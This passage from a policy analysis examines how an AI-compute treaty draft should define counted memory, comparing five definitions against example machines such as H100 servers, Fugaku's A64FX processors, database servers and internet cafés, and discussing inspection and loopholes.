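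Packaging also affects the count, because note 2 excludes connections to other chips in the same package from interconnect bandwidth. Lian and colleagues describe the GH200's CPU and GPU as sharing a package. If so, the link between them isn't interconnect, and the bandwidth of Grace's memory has to count as DRAM bandwidth, which raises the GPU's total from 4,000 GB/s to about 4,500. If the regulator treated the module as two packages on one board, the link would count as interconnect and the DRAM total would stay at 4,000. Both totals are under the 6,500 GB/s limit, but the same choice could put a chip closer to the limit over it.

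The same question changes the result much more for capacity. A GH200's "copackaged DRAM capacity" could be 96 GB or 576 GB. Nothing like note 1.b requires the exporter to report the capacity of memory outside the package. Bandwidth figures don't show that capacity either, because a 64 GB/s link could connect to 500 GB or 50,000 GB.

### Ignore it, count all of it or count by link speed

A drafter could ignore linked memory, count all the memory that accelerators can reach, or count it only when the link is fast. The table applies each option to MIRI's limit of 1,280 GB. The last column uses a threshold of 100 GB/s in each direction per accelerator.

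| Machines | Ignore linked memory | Count all of it | Count it if the link is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen H100s, 4,000 GB of host memory | 1,280 GB: exempt | 5,280 GB: register | 1,280 GB: exempt |
| One H200, 1,500 GB of host memory | 141 GB: exempt | 1,641 GB: register | 141 GB: exempt |
| Three GH200s with 480 GB of CPU memory each | 288 GB: exempt | 1,728 GB: register | 1,728 GB: register |
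| One Vera CPU with two Rubin GPUs | 576 GB: exempt | 2,076 GB: register | 2,076 GB: register |

Ignoring linked memory is the simplest rule and burdens the fewest owners. Parshall reads the MIRI draft this way. The rule was reasonable when offloading was slow, but a cap on training that ignored linked memory would now do little to limit model size.

Link speed is the wrong test for which memory to count in a cap on training, although it offers a compromise by including Grace and Vera but exempting ordinary servers. It would exempt the sixteen H100s, which lose less than 4% of their speed over ordinary PCI Express. A Cerebras wafer has the computing speed of about 12.6 H100s but at most 300 GB/s of outside connections, or 24 GB/s per H100-equivalent. That is less than half of what PCI Express gives an H100, yet Cerebras sold the system for training with weights in an external unit.

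The threshold would also become outdated quickly. AMD's Venice CPU already supports links that carry 128 GB/s in each direction, so two servers with the same amount of host memory could have different legal status because one was newer. Inspectors would need a standard way to measure link speed, because it varies with transfer size. Lian and colleagues found that the GH200's link needed transfers of about 64 MB to reach full speed and could fall to 50 GB/s with small ones.

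Link speed is more useful in a cap on running models, which would limit bandwidth. Such a cap could count linked memory at the speed of the link or the memory, whichever is slower. An H100's host memory would then add 64 GB/s to the 3,350 GB/s of its HBM. A CPU that runs part of the model itself would need a separate count, based on the full speed of its memory.

For a cap on training, counting all linked memory is the most reliable option, but a limit of 1,280 GB would require many more registrations. An eight-chip H100 server with 2,000 GB of host memory would have to register, although Rahman expected such servers to be well below the limit. A separate, higher limit on total memory would reduce the burden. At 5,300 GB, it would exempt the sixteen H100s in the table and allow the training state of about 330 billion parameters. That ceiling is no stricter than the one calculated for offloaded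 optimizer state, but it would stop owners from training still larger models by adding cheap host memory. Drafters who want to keep the ceiling at 80 billion parameters would have to accept the extra registrations.

The treaty also has to specify which linked memory counts, since a server can reach memory in another building over a network. MIRI's draft treats chips as one cluster when the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, and the same threshold would work for memory. At that speed, offloading made training of the 240-billion-parameter model take about 2.7 times as long, so the threshold would exclude little useful memory. Every PCI Express link in the table above is faster, so ordinary host memory would count.

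A pool shared by several sites should count in full at each site that can reach it over such a link. If each site declared only its current share, the owner could use software to reassign the whole pool to one site after an inspection. US export law already has a comparable rule for processing power. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule adds together the processing power of data centres that share resources and work as a unified whole over digital links.

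## Keeping supercomputers, ordinary servers and home computers out of the count

Counting linked memory would mean that more AI servers have to be registered. Other ways of widening the definition would also cover weather computers, bank databases and school computer rooms. The number of machines covered depends on which memory counts and which processors it has to belong to.

### Scientific computers with high-bandwidth memory

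Even a cap that counts only HBM covers a few machines built for science. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that four designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the HBM supply in 2025. The rest includes HBM for other companies' AI chips, so the share left for other uses is even smaller. However, Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars, and older HBM costs less per gigabyte, so the non-AI share of capacity could be somewhat larger than the non-AI share of spending.

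Fujitsu's A64FX, the processor in Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, is a CPU with 32 GB of HBM in its package. Forty of them have exactly 1,280 GB, so the forty-first takes a site over MIRI's memory limit. Each performs about 13.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its higher clock speed, which gives

41 × 13.5 ÷ 989 ≈ 0.56 H100-equivalents.

The table compares this group with the smallest groups of other processors that exceed the limit. The figures in the last column apply if each group runs at half its maximum speed.

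| Processor | HBM each | Number needed to exceed 1,280 GB | H100-equivalents | Time to fully train an 80-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu A64FX | 32 GB | 41 | 0.56 | 88 years |
| Intel Xeon Max 9480 | 64 GB | 21 | 2.3 | 21 years |
| AMD MI300A | 128 GB | 11 | 10.9 | 4.5 years |
| NVIDIA H100, for comparison | 80 GB | 17 | 17 | 2.9 years |

The A64FX has no circuits for matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of the work in AI. Intel's Xeon Max has these circuits, but it is a CPU and runs at about a ninth of an H100's speed. The MI300A has the same kind of GPU as the MI300X, which AMD sells for AI, so a cap on training should treat the two alike.

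Counting memory capacity would give similar totals for Fugaku and El Capitan, despite their very different computing power. Fugaku's 158,976 A64FX processors have 5.1 million GB of HBM. El Capitan, the American supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has 44,544 MI300As with 5.7 million GB. But El Capitan amounts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents and Fugaku to only about 2,200. Running at half its maximum speed, El Capitan would take 13 hours to perform the 10²⁴ operations that MIRI's draft prohibits, while Fugaku would take 11 days at half speed and probably much longer in practice.

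Fugaku has in fact trained a language model. In 2024 a Japanese group that included Fujitsu and the research institute RIKEN released Fugaku-LLM, which has 13 billion parameters. The group trained it on 380 billion tokens, using 13,824 of Fugaku's processors. By the usual estimate, that took

6 × 13 billion × 380 billion ≈ 3.0 × 10²² operations.

This is 3% of the number of operations that would break the ban, but three times the 10²² operations above which Scher and colleagues would require approval before training starts.

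Both supercomputers are far over the compute limit, so the memory limit makes no difference to them, but it does affect smaller installations of the same hardware. One rack of Fugaku has 384 processors, with 12,288 GB of memory and 5.2 H100-equivalents of compute. Stony Brook University in New York built a test machine called Ookami from about 175 A64FX processors, with about 5,600 GB of memory and 2 H100-equivalents of compute. Both machines would have to register because of their memory alone, although neither could train a large model in a reasonable time.

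Some programmable chips and network equipment also contain HBM. AMD's Alveo V80, a card whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure, has 32 GB, so 41 of them exceed the limit too. Each card has perhaps 3% of an H100's speed, judging by its number of multipliers. Broadcom's Jericho2 router chip has 8 GB of HBM, which holds data packets waiting for a free connection. A network operator with 161 of these chips in one building would have 1,288 GB of HBM but could not train anything with them. A cap on "accelerator memory" would exclude the router chips, but a cap on "all HBM at the site" would count them.

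### How much DRAM goes to AI

For a cap in gigabytes, the best measure of DRAM output is capacity. The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times forecasts world DRAM capacity of 40 exabytes, or 40 billion GB, in 2026, as reported in TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025). According to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), HBM will account for about 9% of DRAM supply by the end of 2026 and 13% a year later. Nine percent of 40 billion GB is 3.6 billion GB.

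HBM's share of factory capacity is much larger, at 22% of the silicon wafers that the three main makers process. On those figures, a gigabyte of HBM uses nearly three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of other DRAM. The Commercial Times forecast counts each gigabyte of HBM as four and each gigabyte of GDDR7 as 1.7, and predicts that AI will take nearly 20% of this weighted output. Neither percentage is the share of gigabytes that goes to AI.

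The estimates for servers differ even more:

- Pant (2026), in *Forecast*, a report by the research firm Gartner, expects servers to take 38% of DRAM capacity in 2026 and 45% of revenue.
- CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* cites estimates that data centres will take 50% to 70% of all memory chips made in 2026.
- CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* gives roughly 70% of memory output.
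- DIGITIMES's *DRAM連漲10個月 2027年伺服器需求佔比衝6成以上* (2026) puts servers at more than 60% of DRAM demand in 2027.

The CSIS figures cover all data centres, not just those for AI, and may include flash. The figures from Gartner and DIGITIMES are hard to reconcile if both measure capacity. DRAM shipments grew by about 4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, while revenue grew by 369%. If shipments keep growing that slowly, servers' share could rise from 38% to 60% in a year only if all other buyers got about a third less memory. More likely, one figure measures revenue or Gartner's March forecast was too low. I use Gartner's figure because it specifies capacity, but the number of servers I estimate below could be 50% higher.

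Thirty-eight percent of 40 billion GB is about 15 billion GB, or about 12 billion if Gartner's server figure includes HBM. At 1,000 GB per server, that is enough for 12 to 15 million servers a year. The table compares this with the number of AI servers. Because the limit applies to a whole site, the table shows how many machines each definition could cover, not how many owners would have to register.

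| What counts towards the limit | Machines it could reach | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on AI accelerators or linked to them | About 2.5 million servers in total | 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, eight per server |
| HBM in any processor | A small addition | Less than 10% of HBM by value |
| Any DRAM in a server | Another 12 to 15 million servers each year | Gartner's share, 1,000 GB per server |
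| Any DRAM | More than a billion phones and PCs each year as well | Typical annual sales |

Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, covers the most advanced AI chips and leaves out graphics cards.

More of the world's ordinary server DRAM is also going into AI systems, because they now have more CPUs per GPU. AI servers have typically had one CPU for every eight GPUs, but TrendForce (2026) reports a shift to one for every four or fewer, because AI agents increase the CPUs' workload. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack has one for every two. There is reason for a cap on training to count the server DRAM in these systems.

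### Database servers and the draft's missing line

A database server keeps as much of its data as possible in DRAM, because reading from a drive takes far longer. A server with two of Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P CPUs has room for 24 memory modules. With 128 GB modules, it has 3,072 GB, more than twice MIRI's limit. Amazon rents single machines with ten times as much memory to companies that keep a whole business database in memory.

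Whether such a server counts under the MIRI draft depends on how much repurposed hardware its term "AI chips" covers. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that no "bright line" separates AI chips from others. They therefore rely on a cluster's total operations per second, and want monitoring for any cluster above the limit whose chips could be configured to train or run AI. Their examples include "every supercomputer", which would cover Fugaku even though it has only CPUs.

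This approach made some sense when the limit was on compute alone, because a few database servers are too slow to reach it. The two Xeons in the example have matrix circuits and together perform about 520 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.53 H100-equivalents, so it takes 31 such servers to pass the compute limit. The missing line matters much more under the memory amendment, because a single server exceeds the limit if the Xeons are AI chips and their DRAM is accelerator memory. MIRI surely didn't intend this, but an inspector could conclude it from the definition and the notes together.

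A minimum speed per chip would not separate these CPUs from AI chips. A Xeon 6980P can perform up to about 260 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 148 trillion for NVIDIA's H20. The H20's advantage is its memory bandwidth, which matters less for training.

The treaty could instead apply the memory limit only to sites with at least one accelerator, and define accelerators as GPUs and similar products. CPUs on their own would then count only towards the compute limit. Fugaku would still have to register, while Ookami and the database server would not. The MI300A would still count as an accelerator because it contains a GPU.

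This would leave a gap that may be larger than it looks. Sixty Xeon 6980P CPUs amount to 15.9 H100-equivalents, just within the compute limit, and their 30 servers could hold 92,000 GB of memory. At about $12,500 each, the CPUs would cost $750,000, compared with around $500,000 for sixteen H100s in 2025. They would also use about three times as much electricity, and the software for training large models on CPUs is much less developed. I think these disadvantages make the gap tolerable for now, but each new generation of server CPUs will reduce them.

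Koopmanschap and Barten draw a simpler line. Their analysis of treaty enforcement covers only AI accelerators and leaves for later research whether consumer GPUs and CPUs could be used to break a treaty. They find that inspectors can keep control of chips in monitored facilities even if the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, because the inspectors monitor each chip individually. This finding depends partly on the agreement excluding older and general-purpose chips, which have no built-in security features.

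The MIRI draft covers more of the hardware that someone might use to evade the treaty, but inspectors would have to verify chips that Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion doesn't cover.

### Offices, schools and homes

No ordinary home comes close to 1,280 GB under any of these definitions. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that nobody would cross by accident with "a few old gaming consoles", and the memory clause still achieves this, since 81 PlayStation 5s are needed to exceed the limit. The exceptions are hobbyists with second-hand servers, which can have 1,536 GB of older DRAM, and owners of several desktops with large pools of shared memory.

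Offices and schools are a bigger problem for a cap on all DRAM. Eighty-one PCs with 16 GB each have 1,296 GB of DRAM in total, so a school with three computer rooms would have to register. Counting only memory that belongs to accelerators solves this problem if the PCs have no graphics cards and the treaty doesn't treat the small graphics circuits in their CPUs as accelerators.

An internet café is harder to leave out. A hundred gaming PCs with 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti cards have 1,600 GB of GDDR and nearly 5 H100-equivalents. Even with a fast enough network, which the café lacks, they would take about ten years to fully train an 80-billion-parameter model. But someone could move the same cards into proper servers, so a cap that counts GDDR can't use their design as a reason to exempt them.

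### What each narrowing test lets through

A minimum processing speed for the whole site is still the most useful test. The earlier floor of 1 H100-equivalent would exempt 41 A64FX processors but not Ookami, the Fugaku rack or the café. If CPU arithmetic counted, two of the Xeon database servers would also reach the floor. A floor of 6 would exempt all of these, but it would let evaders use more computing power at each site. Suppose a secret training run needs 960 H100-equivalents, the computing power of sixty sites at MIRI's compute limit. With a floor of 1, the evader would need more than 960 sites just under the floor, though each could have any amount of memory. With a floor of 6, about 160 would be enough.

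A minimum bandwidth is a poor way to exclude these machines. The A64FX, the slowest processor in the first table, has a bandwidth of 1,024 GB/s, just above the 1,000 GB/s minimum considered earlier, so it would still count. The test would also treat ordinary servers differently depending on their age. Venice would count, but AMD's previous generation of server CPUs, with 12 memory channels and about 614 GB/s, would be exempt.

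Another possible test compares a chip's speed in 16-bit arithmetic with its speed in 64-bit arithmetic. AI can use rough numbers, but many scientific simulations need 64-bit precision, so a scientific chip should have a lower ratio. The ratios are:

- 4 for the A64FX
- 8 for the MI300A and the MI325X
- 15 for the H100
- 32 for the Xeon Max
- about 128 for the RTX 5090.

A threshold of 10 would exempt the MI325X, one of the most capable AI chips in this comparison, but still count an Intel CPU. A threshold of 5 works better, but it exempts little besides the A64FX. The ratio also doesn't depend on the chip's overall speed. A company could lower it by adding 64-bit circuits without making the chip any worse at AI.

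The draft's article on chip use would let the treaty's technical body restrict the precision at which chips operate, to help inspectors distinguish AI from other work. A supercomputer centre might agree to switch off 16-bit arithmetic, which would make an MI300A about eight times slower at training. But El Capitan is so large that it could still perform 10²⁴ operations in about four days using 64-bit arithmetic at half its maximum speed. The restriction would work better on a small cluster, which would then need decades to perform as many operations. It would also harm some legitimate research, because scientists increasingly use 16-bit arithmetic to speed up parts of their simulations.

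**Exempting machines by declared use** would be easy to write into the rules but would leave the most AI hardware uncounted. The owner of a weather computer can load training software without changing any hardware, and researchers have already trained a language model on Fugaku, a scientific supercomputer. Declarations are still useful if inspectors check them. Scher and colleagues' methods for monitoring a registered site include having operators declare their workloads and rerunning some of those workloads to check the declarations.

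| Test | Non-AI machines it still covers | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 H100-equivalent at the site | Ookami, a rack of Fugaku, the internet café | Many very small sites with unlimited memory |
| At least 1,000 GB/s per processor | A64FX, new server CPUs | Large, slow AI memory such as that on Huawei's Atlas card |
| 16-bit speed at least 10 times 64-bit speed | Gaming cards, many server CPUs | MI300A and MI325X |
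| Declared use | Few | Any site that makes a false declaration |
| Memory limit only for sites with accelerators | The internet café, if graphics cards count | Clusters of fast CPUs under the compute limit |

### Registering a supercomputer without opening it fully

The United States uses El Capitan to simulate nuclear weapons and would not let foreign inspectors walk around it freely. But exempting it would leave one of the world's largest training machines outside the treaty. The draft tries to avoid both problems by letting inspection differ from site to site.

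Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the technical body would consider how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring, stricter security and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues mention military and intelligence data centres, some of which may exceed 16 H100-equivalents for work that has nothing to do with AI. They acknowledge that treating clusters differently might weaken the agreement if other countries thought it was unfair.

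Even under lighter inspection, a machine this fast would need continuous monitoring, because a monthly visit could easily miss a 13-hour training run. The monitoring would have to measure something that reveals little about the simulations, such as traffic between processors or the precision of their arithmetic. Electricity use alone probably wouldn't be enough, because a large simulation can draw about as much power as a training run.

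Yearly inspections would be enough for a slow machine like Ookami. Even at its maximum speed, it would need about 16 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors who checked each year that nobody had added accelerators would have plenty of time to act.

The draft also asks governments to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers, to make monitoring easier. Scher and colleagues accept that this may not be worth the inconvenience. The MI300A's CPU and GPU can't be separated because they share a package.

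### How much overlap to accept

The best argument for accepting some overlap is that the largest scientific machines could be used to break the treaty. They are also easy to find, because most belong to governments and universities that publish details of them. Scientific machines that are poor at AI may also become less common. RIKEN plans to use NVIDIA GPUs alongside Fujitsu CPUs in Fugaku's successor, so that machine will belong in the count under any definition. Finally, every exemption gives chip designers a new target to design for, as NVIDIA showed with the RTX 6000D.

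The argument against is that registration under the MIRI draft is demanding. Governments would have 120 days to move every covered cluster into a declared facility and list its chips, and would then have to update the list at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips and would usually have to give 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. A national laboratory could manage this, but a hospital with two database servers would find it hard, and it would have good reasons to keep inspectors away from patient records.

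Counting too many ordinary computers would also make secret sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as facilities get smaller, detecting hidden ones is the first part of enforcement to fail, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are so many buildings to check. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s. Below that, inspectors depend more on sales records and informants. If every organisation with two large servers had to register, many would fail to because they didn't know about the rule, and inspectors would have to investigate them alongside the few that were hiding something.

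The overlap from HBM therefore seems acceptable, especially if slow machines get lighter inspection, because it affects only a few known sites. The overlap from ordinary server DRAM seems unacceptable because it would add at least 12 million machines a year to a system designed for about 20 million AI chips, and nearly all of the extra inspections would be of machines running databases, websites and email.

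## Writing the definition and testing it on one list of machines

How many ordinary computers a treaty covers depends on how it defines "accelerator" and "memory", and the examples in MIRI's draft don't settle this. Scher and colleagues name four clusters that would need monitoring: NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack, three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, Huawei's CloudMatrix384, and a group of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips. All four exceed the compute limit, so the treaty would cover them however inspectors counted their memory, including the TPU group, which has only 1,024 GB. Examples whose coverage depends on memory alone would be more useful.

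### Five definitions in treaty language

The five definitions below share some terms. An accelerator is a GPU, TPU or similar processor built for parallel arithmetic, including one that shares a package with a CPU. A CPU on its own is not an accelerator, and an annex would set a minimum speed to leave out the small graphics circuits in office PCs. Each site may have up to 1,280 gigabytes of "counted memory" without registering. Counted memory means:

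- Definition A (HBM only): all high-bandwidth memory at the site, whether loose or packaged with any processor. High-bandwidth memory is DRAM with a maximum rated bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, measured over the stack if the dies are stacked and over the package if they are not.
- Definition B (DRAM packaged or soldered with an accelerator): all DRAM that connects to an accelerator without passing through another processor, whether it is in the accelerator's package or mounted on the same card or board.
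- Definition C (B plus SRAM): all memory under definition B, and all SRAM on the accelerator's dies.
- Definition D (everything the accelerator can address): all memory of any type from which an accelerator at the site can read at more than 25 gigabits per second, directly or through another processor, except drives that only store files. A pool shared with other sites counts in full.
- Definition E (weighted by speed): all memory under definition D, with each part multiplied by a weight that depends on how fast one accelerator can read it.

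Definition B uses "mounted" because "soldered" would miss low-power memory on plug-in modules, which a card maker could adopt just to escape the count. For NVIDIA's GH200, the condition about passing through another processor means that only the GPU's own 96 GB counts and the CPU's 480 GB is excluded, even if a lawyer argues that the two chips share a package.

The treaty also has to define a gigabyte. Memory makers use 2³⁰ bytes, about 1.07 billion, which is why AMD can describe eight chips of 256 GB as having 2 TB. If an inspector counted a gigabyte as exactly a billion bytes, sixteen H100s would have 1,374 GB and exceed MIRI's limit, which is based on that number of chips.

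No treaty or export rule uses definition E. It is an invented example, included to test the idea that slow memory should count for less. The formula is

counted memory = capacity × min(1, bandwidth ÷ 3,350 GB/s).

The 3,350 GB/s is the memory bandwidth that NVIDIA lists for the standard H100, and "min" keeps faster memory from counting for more than its actual capacity. An RTX 4090 rebuilt with 48 GB reads its memory at 1,008 GB/s, so it counts as 48 × 1,008 ÷ 3,350 ≈ 14 GB. A treaty would have to name the version of the H100, because the plug-in card reads its memory at only 2,000 GB/s, according to PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*.

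### The results for eight sites

The list has two AI servers, a group of rebuilt RTX 4090s, three Mac Studios, a Cerebras CS-3 with its smallest external memory unit, a database server with and without an accelerator, and 41 of Fujitsu's A64FX processors. The H100 server has 2,000 GB of host memory, as in the earlier example. The table also uses 2,000 GB as an assumed figure for the MI325X server and the graphics cards. The database server has the two Xeon CPUs described earlier, but with 4,000 GB of DRAM. Its accelerator is the plug-in H100, which performs about 757 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity.

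Under definition E, host memory counts at the speed of the link. PNY lists 128 GB/s for the H100 card's link, but that figure is the total for both directions, so the table uses 64 GB/s.

Figures in bold exceed 1,280 GB. The table leaves out ordinary processor caches, which would add at most about 3 GB to any row.

| Site | A: HBM only | B: DRAM with accelerator | C: B plus SRAM | D: all addressable | E: weighted | H100-equivalents (limit 16) |
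|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip H100 server | 640 | 640 | 640 | **2,640** | 678 | 8 |
| Eight-chip MI325X server | **2,048** | **2,048** | **2,048** | **4,048** | **2,086** | 10.6 |
| 32 graphics cards of 48 GB | 0 | **1,536** | **1,536** | **3,536** | 481 | 10.7 |
| Three 512 GB desktops | 0 | **1,536** | **1,536** | **1,536** | 376 | 0.1 |
| Cerebras CS-3 with a 1.5 TB unit | 0 | 0 | 44 | **1,544** | 178 | 12.6 |
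| Database server, 4 TB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The same server with one H100 card | 80 | 80 | 80 | **4,080** | 124 | 1.3 |
| 41 A64FX processors | **1,312** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The H100 server, the MI325X server, the graphics cards and the CS-3 are the dangerous machines for a cap on training. Each has at least 8 H100-equivalents and can hold the training state of a model with more than 80 billion parameters, although the H100 server needs its host memory to do so. The other four machines are nearly harmless, because even the fastest of them would take decades to train such a model.

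The next table sorts the results on that basis. The last column adds the floor considered earlier, which applies the memory limit only to sites whose accelerators total at least 1 H100-equivalent.

| Definition | Dangerous machines it misses | Harmless machines it catches | Harmless machines it catches with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | H100 server, graphics cards, CS-3 | A64FX processors | None |
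| B | H100 server, CS-3 | Desktops | None |
| C | H100 server, CS-3 | Desktops | None |
| D | None | Desktops, database server with an accelerator | None |
| E | H100 server, graphics cards, CS-3 | None | None |

Definition D with a floor classifies all eight machines correctly, but eight hand-picked machines are a small test. The database server with one H100 card is only narrowly exempt, since its accelerator has 0.77 H100-equivalents and the standard H100 would bring it to exactly 1. Definition D would also count all 4,000 GB of memory in the server without an accelerator if that server sits in a data centre with a fast network and a server with accelerators on that network can read its memory.

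The bigger drawback of definition D is that owners would have to register ordinary eight-chip H100 servers, which are common. Raising the limit to the 5,300 GB considered earlier would avoid that, but then none of the eight sites would have to register. A treaty could use both limits, 1,280 GB under definition B and 5,300 GB under definition D. With the floor, this would cover the MI325X server and the graphics cards. It would miss the CS-3 with the smallest external unit but cover one with the next size up, 12 TB.

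Adding SRAM changes no result. The choice between definitions A and B matters less for the chips that large AI companies mostly use. Rahman lists nine groups of AI chips, each made up of one kind of chip and just below the compute limit, and six of them exceed 1,280 GB on HBM alone. For example, 26 Huawei Ascend 910C chips have a total of 3,328 GB, and 34 Google TPU v5p chips have 3,230 GB.

Host memory makes much more difference. Rahman estimates that the memory limit would reduce the largest model an undeclared site could train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, assuming the training state stays in accelerator memory. But in the earlier offloading example, sixteen H100s, which are exactly at both limits, train a 240-billion-parameter model with less than a 4% loss of speed. Under any definition except D, an evader with enough host memory could therefore still train a model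 of the size the memory limit was supposed to prevent.

### Why weighting by speed fails for training

Without a floor, Definition E is the only one that exempts all four harmless machines. It does so by giving slow memory so little weight that it also exempts three of the four dangerous ones. Host memory behind an H100's link has a weight of 0.019, so a site could add about 67,000 GB before that memory alone reached the limit. That is enough to hold the training state of a model with more than 4 trillion parameters.

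The formula also gives a lower count when memory is split across smaller chips. Two chips with 96 GB at 1,600 GB/s each count as about 92 GB in total. A single chip with 192 GB at 3,200 GB/s counts as 183 GB, although the total capacity and bandwidth are the same. US export controls had a similar problem with limits on processing speed. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) describes how the regulator added a limit on speed per square millimetre to stop buyers from getting around the rules by combining many smaller chips.

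Weighting memory by speed makes more sense for a cap on running models, because slow memory limits how much text a site can produce. Even there, separate limits on capacity (GB) and speed (GB/s) would be simpler than one combined figure.

### How much the compute limit repairs

None of the eight sites exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, so the compute limit doesn't correct any of the mistakes in the table. It does stop an owner from adding much more of the same hardware. A second MI325X server, a second CS-3 or a 48th graphics card would put a site over the limit.

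The compute limit can't stop an owner from attaching more memory to the same processors. A CS-3 with the 12 TB unit is no faster than the one in the table. Definitions A and B count none of its memory, and definition E counts 1,119 GB, which is under the memory limit.

The compute limit is even weaker for the desktops. An owner could keep more than 500 of the 512 GB Macs at one site before reaching that limit. Under definition A, their memory would never count, but under definition B with a floor of 1 H100-equivalent, the owner would have to register on reaching 33 machines.

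### What inspectors have to see

The MIRI draft already requires a register of the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections of the AI chips in each covered cluster. The register doesn't have to list memory, but it is nearly enough for definition A, because a processor's model normally determines how much HBM is in its package. The other definitions need more information, and some of it is easy to change before an inspection.

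| Definition | What an inspector has to establish | What an owner could change in a day |
|---|---|---|
| A | Model and number of all processors with HBM, and any loose stacks | Whole cards, chips or loose stacks |
| B | Memory actually installed with each accelerator | Whole cards, and memory on plug-in modules |
| C | The same, plus the model of each processor die | The same as for B |
| D | Every memory module, external unit and pool, and every link faster than 25 gigabits per second | Modules, cables and pool settings |
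| E | Everything in D, plus the maximum speed of each connection | The same as for D, plus speed settings |

A register of model names isn't enough for definition B, because it would put the 32 rebuilt graphics cards at only 768 GB in total. Definition C adds almost no work, because each processor model has a fixed amount of SRAM.

Definition D is hard to enforce because host memory is easy to remove. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a government must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to hold a challenge inspection. Other parties may watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles leaving it. A technician can unplug a server's memory modules in minutes and hide them elsewhere in the building, whereas an owner can't take the HBM out of an MI325X server within 24 hours without wrecking the chips.

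The owner may also have more than a day's warning, because the treaty's Executive Council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The Council's first two members are the United States and China, so each government could delay inspections of its own sites. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, unless the Council agrees to change the number. If definition D brings many more sites close to the limit, inspectors will be able to check a smaller share of them.

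One remedy is to count memory slots instead of modules. Inspectors could assume that every slot in a server with accelerators holds the largest module known to fit, unless the owner proves otherwise with seals and purchase records. The draft requires governments to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, and this rule would also have to cover large purchases of memory modules.

Definition E needs all this information and a reliable speed for every connection. The 2022 US export controls had trouble with connection speeds. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, manufacturers could understate a chip's connection speed or sell chips whose speed buyers could change later.

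### Signs that a definition is failing

Companies can design products around a limit. The 2022 US rules controlled fast chips only if they could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. NVIDIA responded with the A800, which connected at 400 GB/s, and the H800, at 300 GB/s. CSET describes this response as legal and reports the US regulator's view that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

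Neither chip was within a few percent of 600 GB/s, so a regulator who looked only for products that close to the limit would have missed both. A better sign is a new version of a leading chip with one specification reduced, the one the rule limits. The RTX 6000D fits this description and was also within 2 GB/s of the reported limit.

In October 2023 the regulator dropped connection speed as a test. According to Rhodium Group, it set the new limit on speed per square millimetre at 5.92, just below the A100's 6.04, and created a second category for chips slightly below the main limits. A memory cap could have a similar second category. Owners of sites with 1,000 to 1,280 GB could be required to declare them but not to accept inspections, which would let the treaty's technical body see whether such sites were becoming more common.

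Some sites will be at the limit for innocent reasons. Sixteen H100s, five MI325Xs and eighty of Google's TPU v5e chips each add up to exactly 1,280 GB. The technical body would need to know how many such sites existed before the treaty, because only an increase would suggest evasion.

Another sign is that companies move memory to a type that doesn't count. The likely destination depends on the definition:

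- Under definition A, they would use GDDR and LPDDR.
- Under definitions B and C, they would use host memory and external units.
- Under definition D, they would use file drives and links just below 25 gigabits per second.
- Under definition E, they would use large amounts of slow memory.

There is little direct evidence so far of a shift to uncounted memory. The closest case is the RTX 6000D's change from HBM to GDDR, which followed a limit on bandwidth, not a rule that counted only HBM. To notice such a shift early, the technical body needs figures for uncounted memory. The treaty could limit only some memory but require declared sites to list all of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security did something similar in January 2026, when it required exporters to report the capacity of packaged DRAM without limiting it. If uncounted memory per H100-equivalent rose quickly at declared sites, it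 would probably be rising at hidden ones too.

A definition can also fail by covering too much. CSET analysed more than 900 AI chip products, including CPUs capable of AI work, and concluded that the US regulator either hadn't meant to control CPUs or hadn't expected them to reach the limits for years. In a treaty, a growing share of registered sites that do no AI work would be a similar sign that the definition is too broad.

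### Legal rules that stop serving their purpose

The treaty limits gigabytes as a proxy because inspectors can't directly limit the danger of a model that nobody has trained yet. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how rules fail when a proxy no longer matches their purpose. Such a rule may be underinclusive, missing things it should cover, or overinclusive, covering things it shouldn't. Some mismatch is acceptable. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is much easier to enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

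The article's best warning for definition A comes from the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wanted makers of digital music recorders to pay royalties, and it expected people to record on digital tape. The act's definition of a digital music recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the act didn't apply because the player copied its music from a hard drive. The court recognised that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but followed the plain wording. The law was obsolete in less than six years. A treaty that names HBM because today's leading chips use it could fail in the same way.

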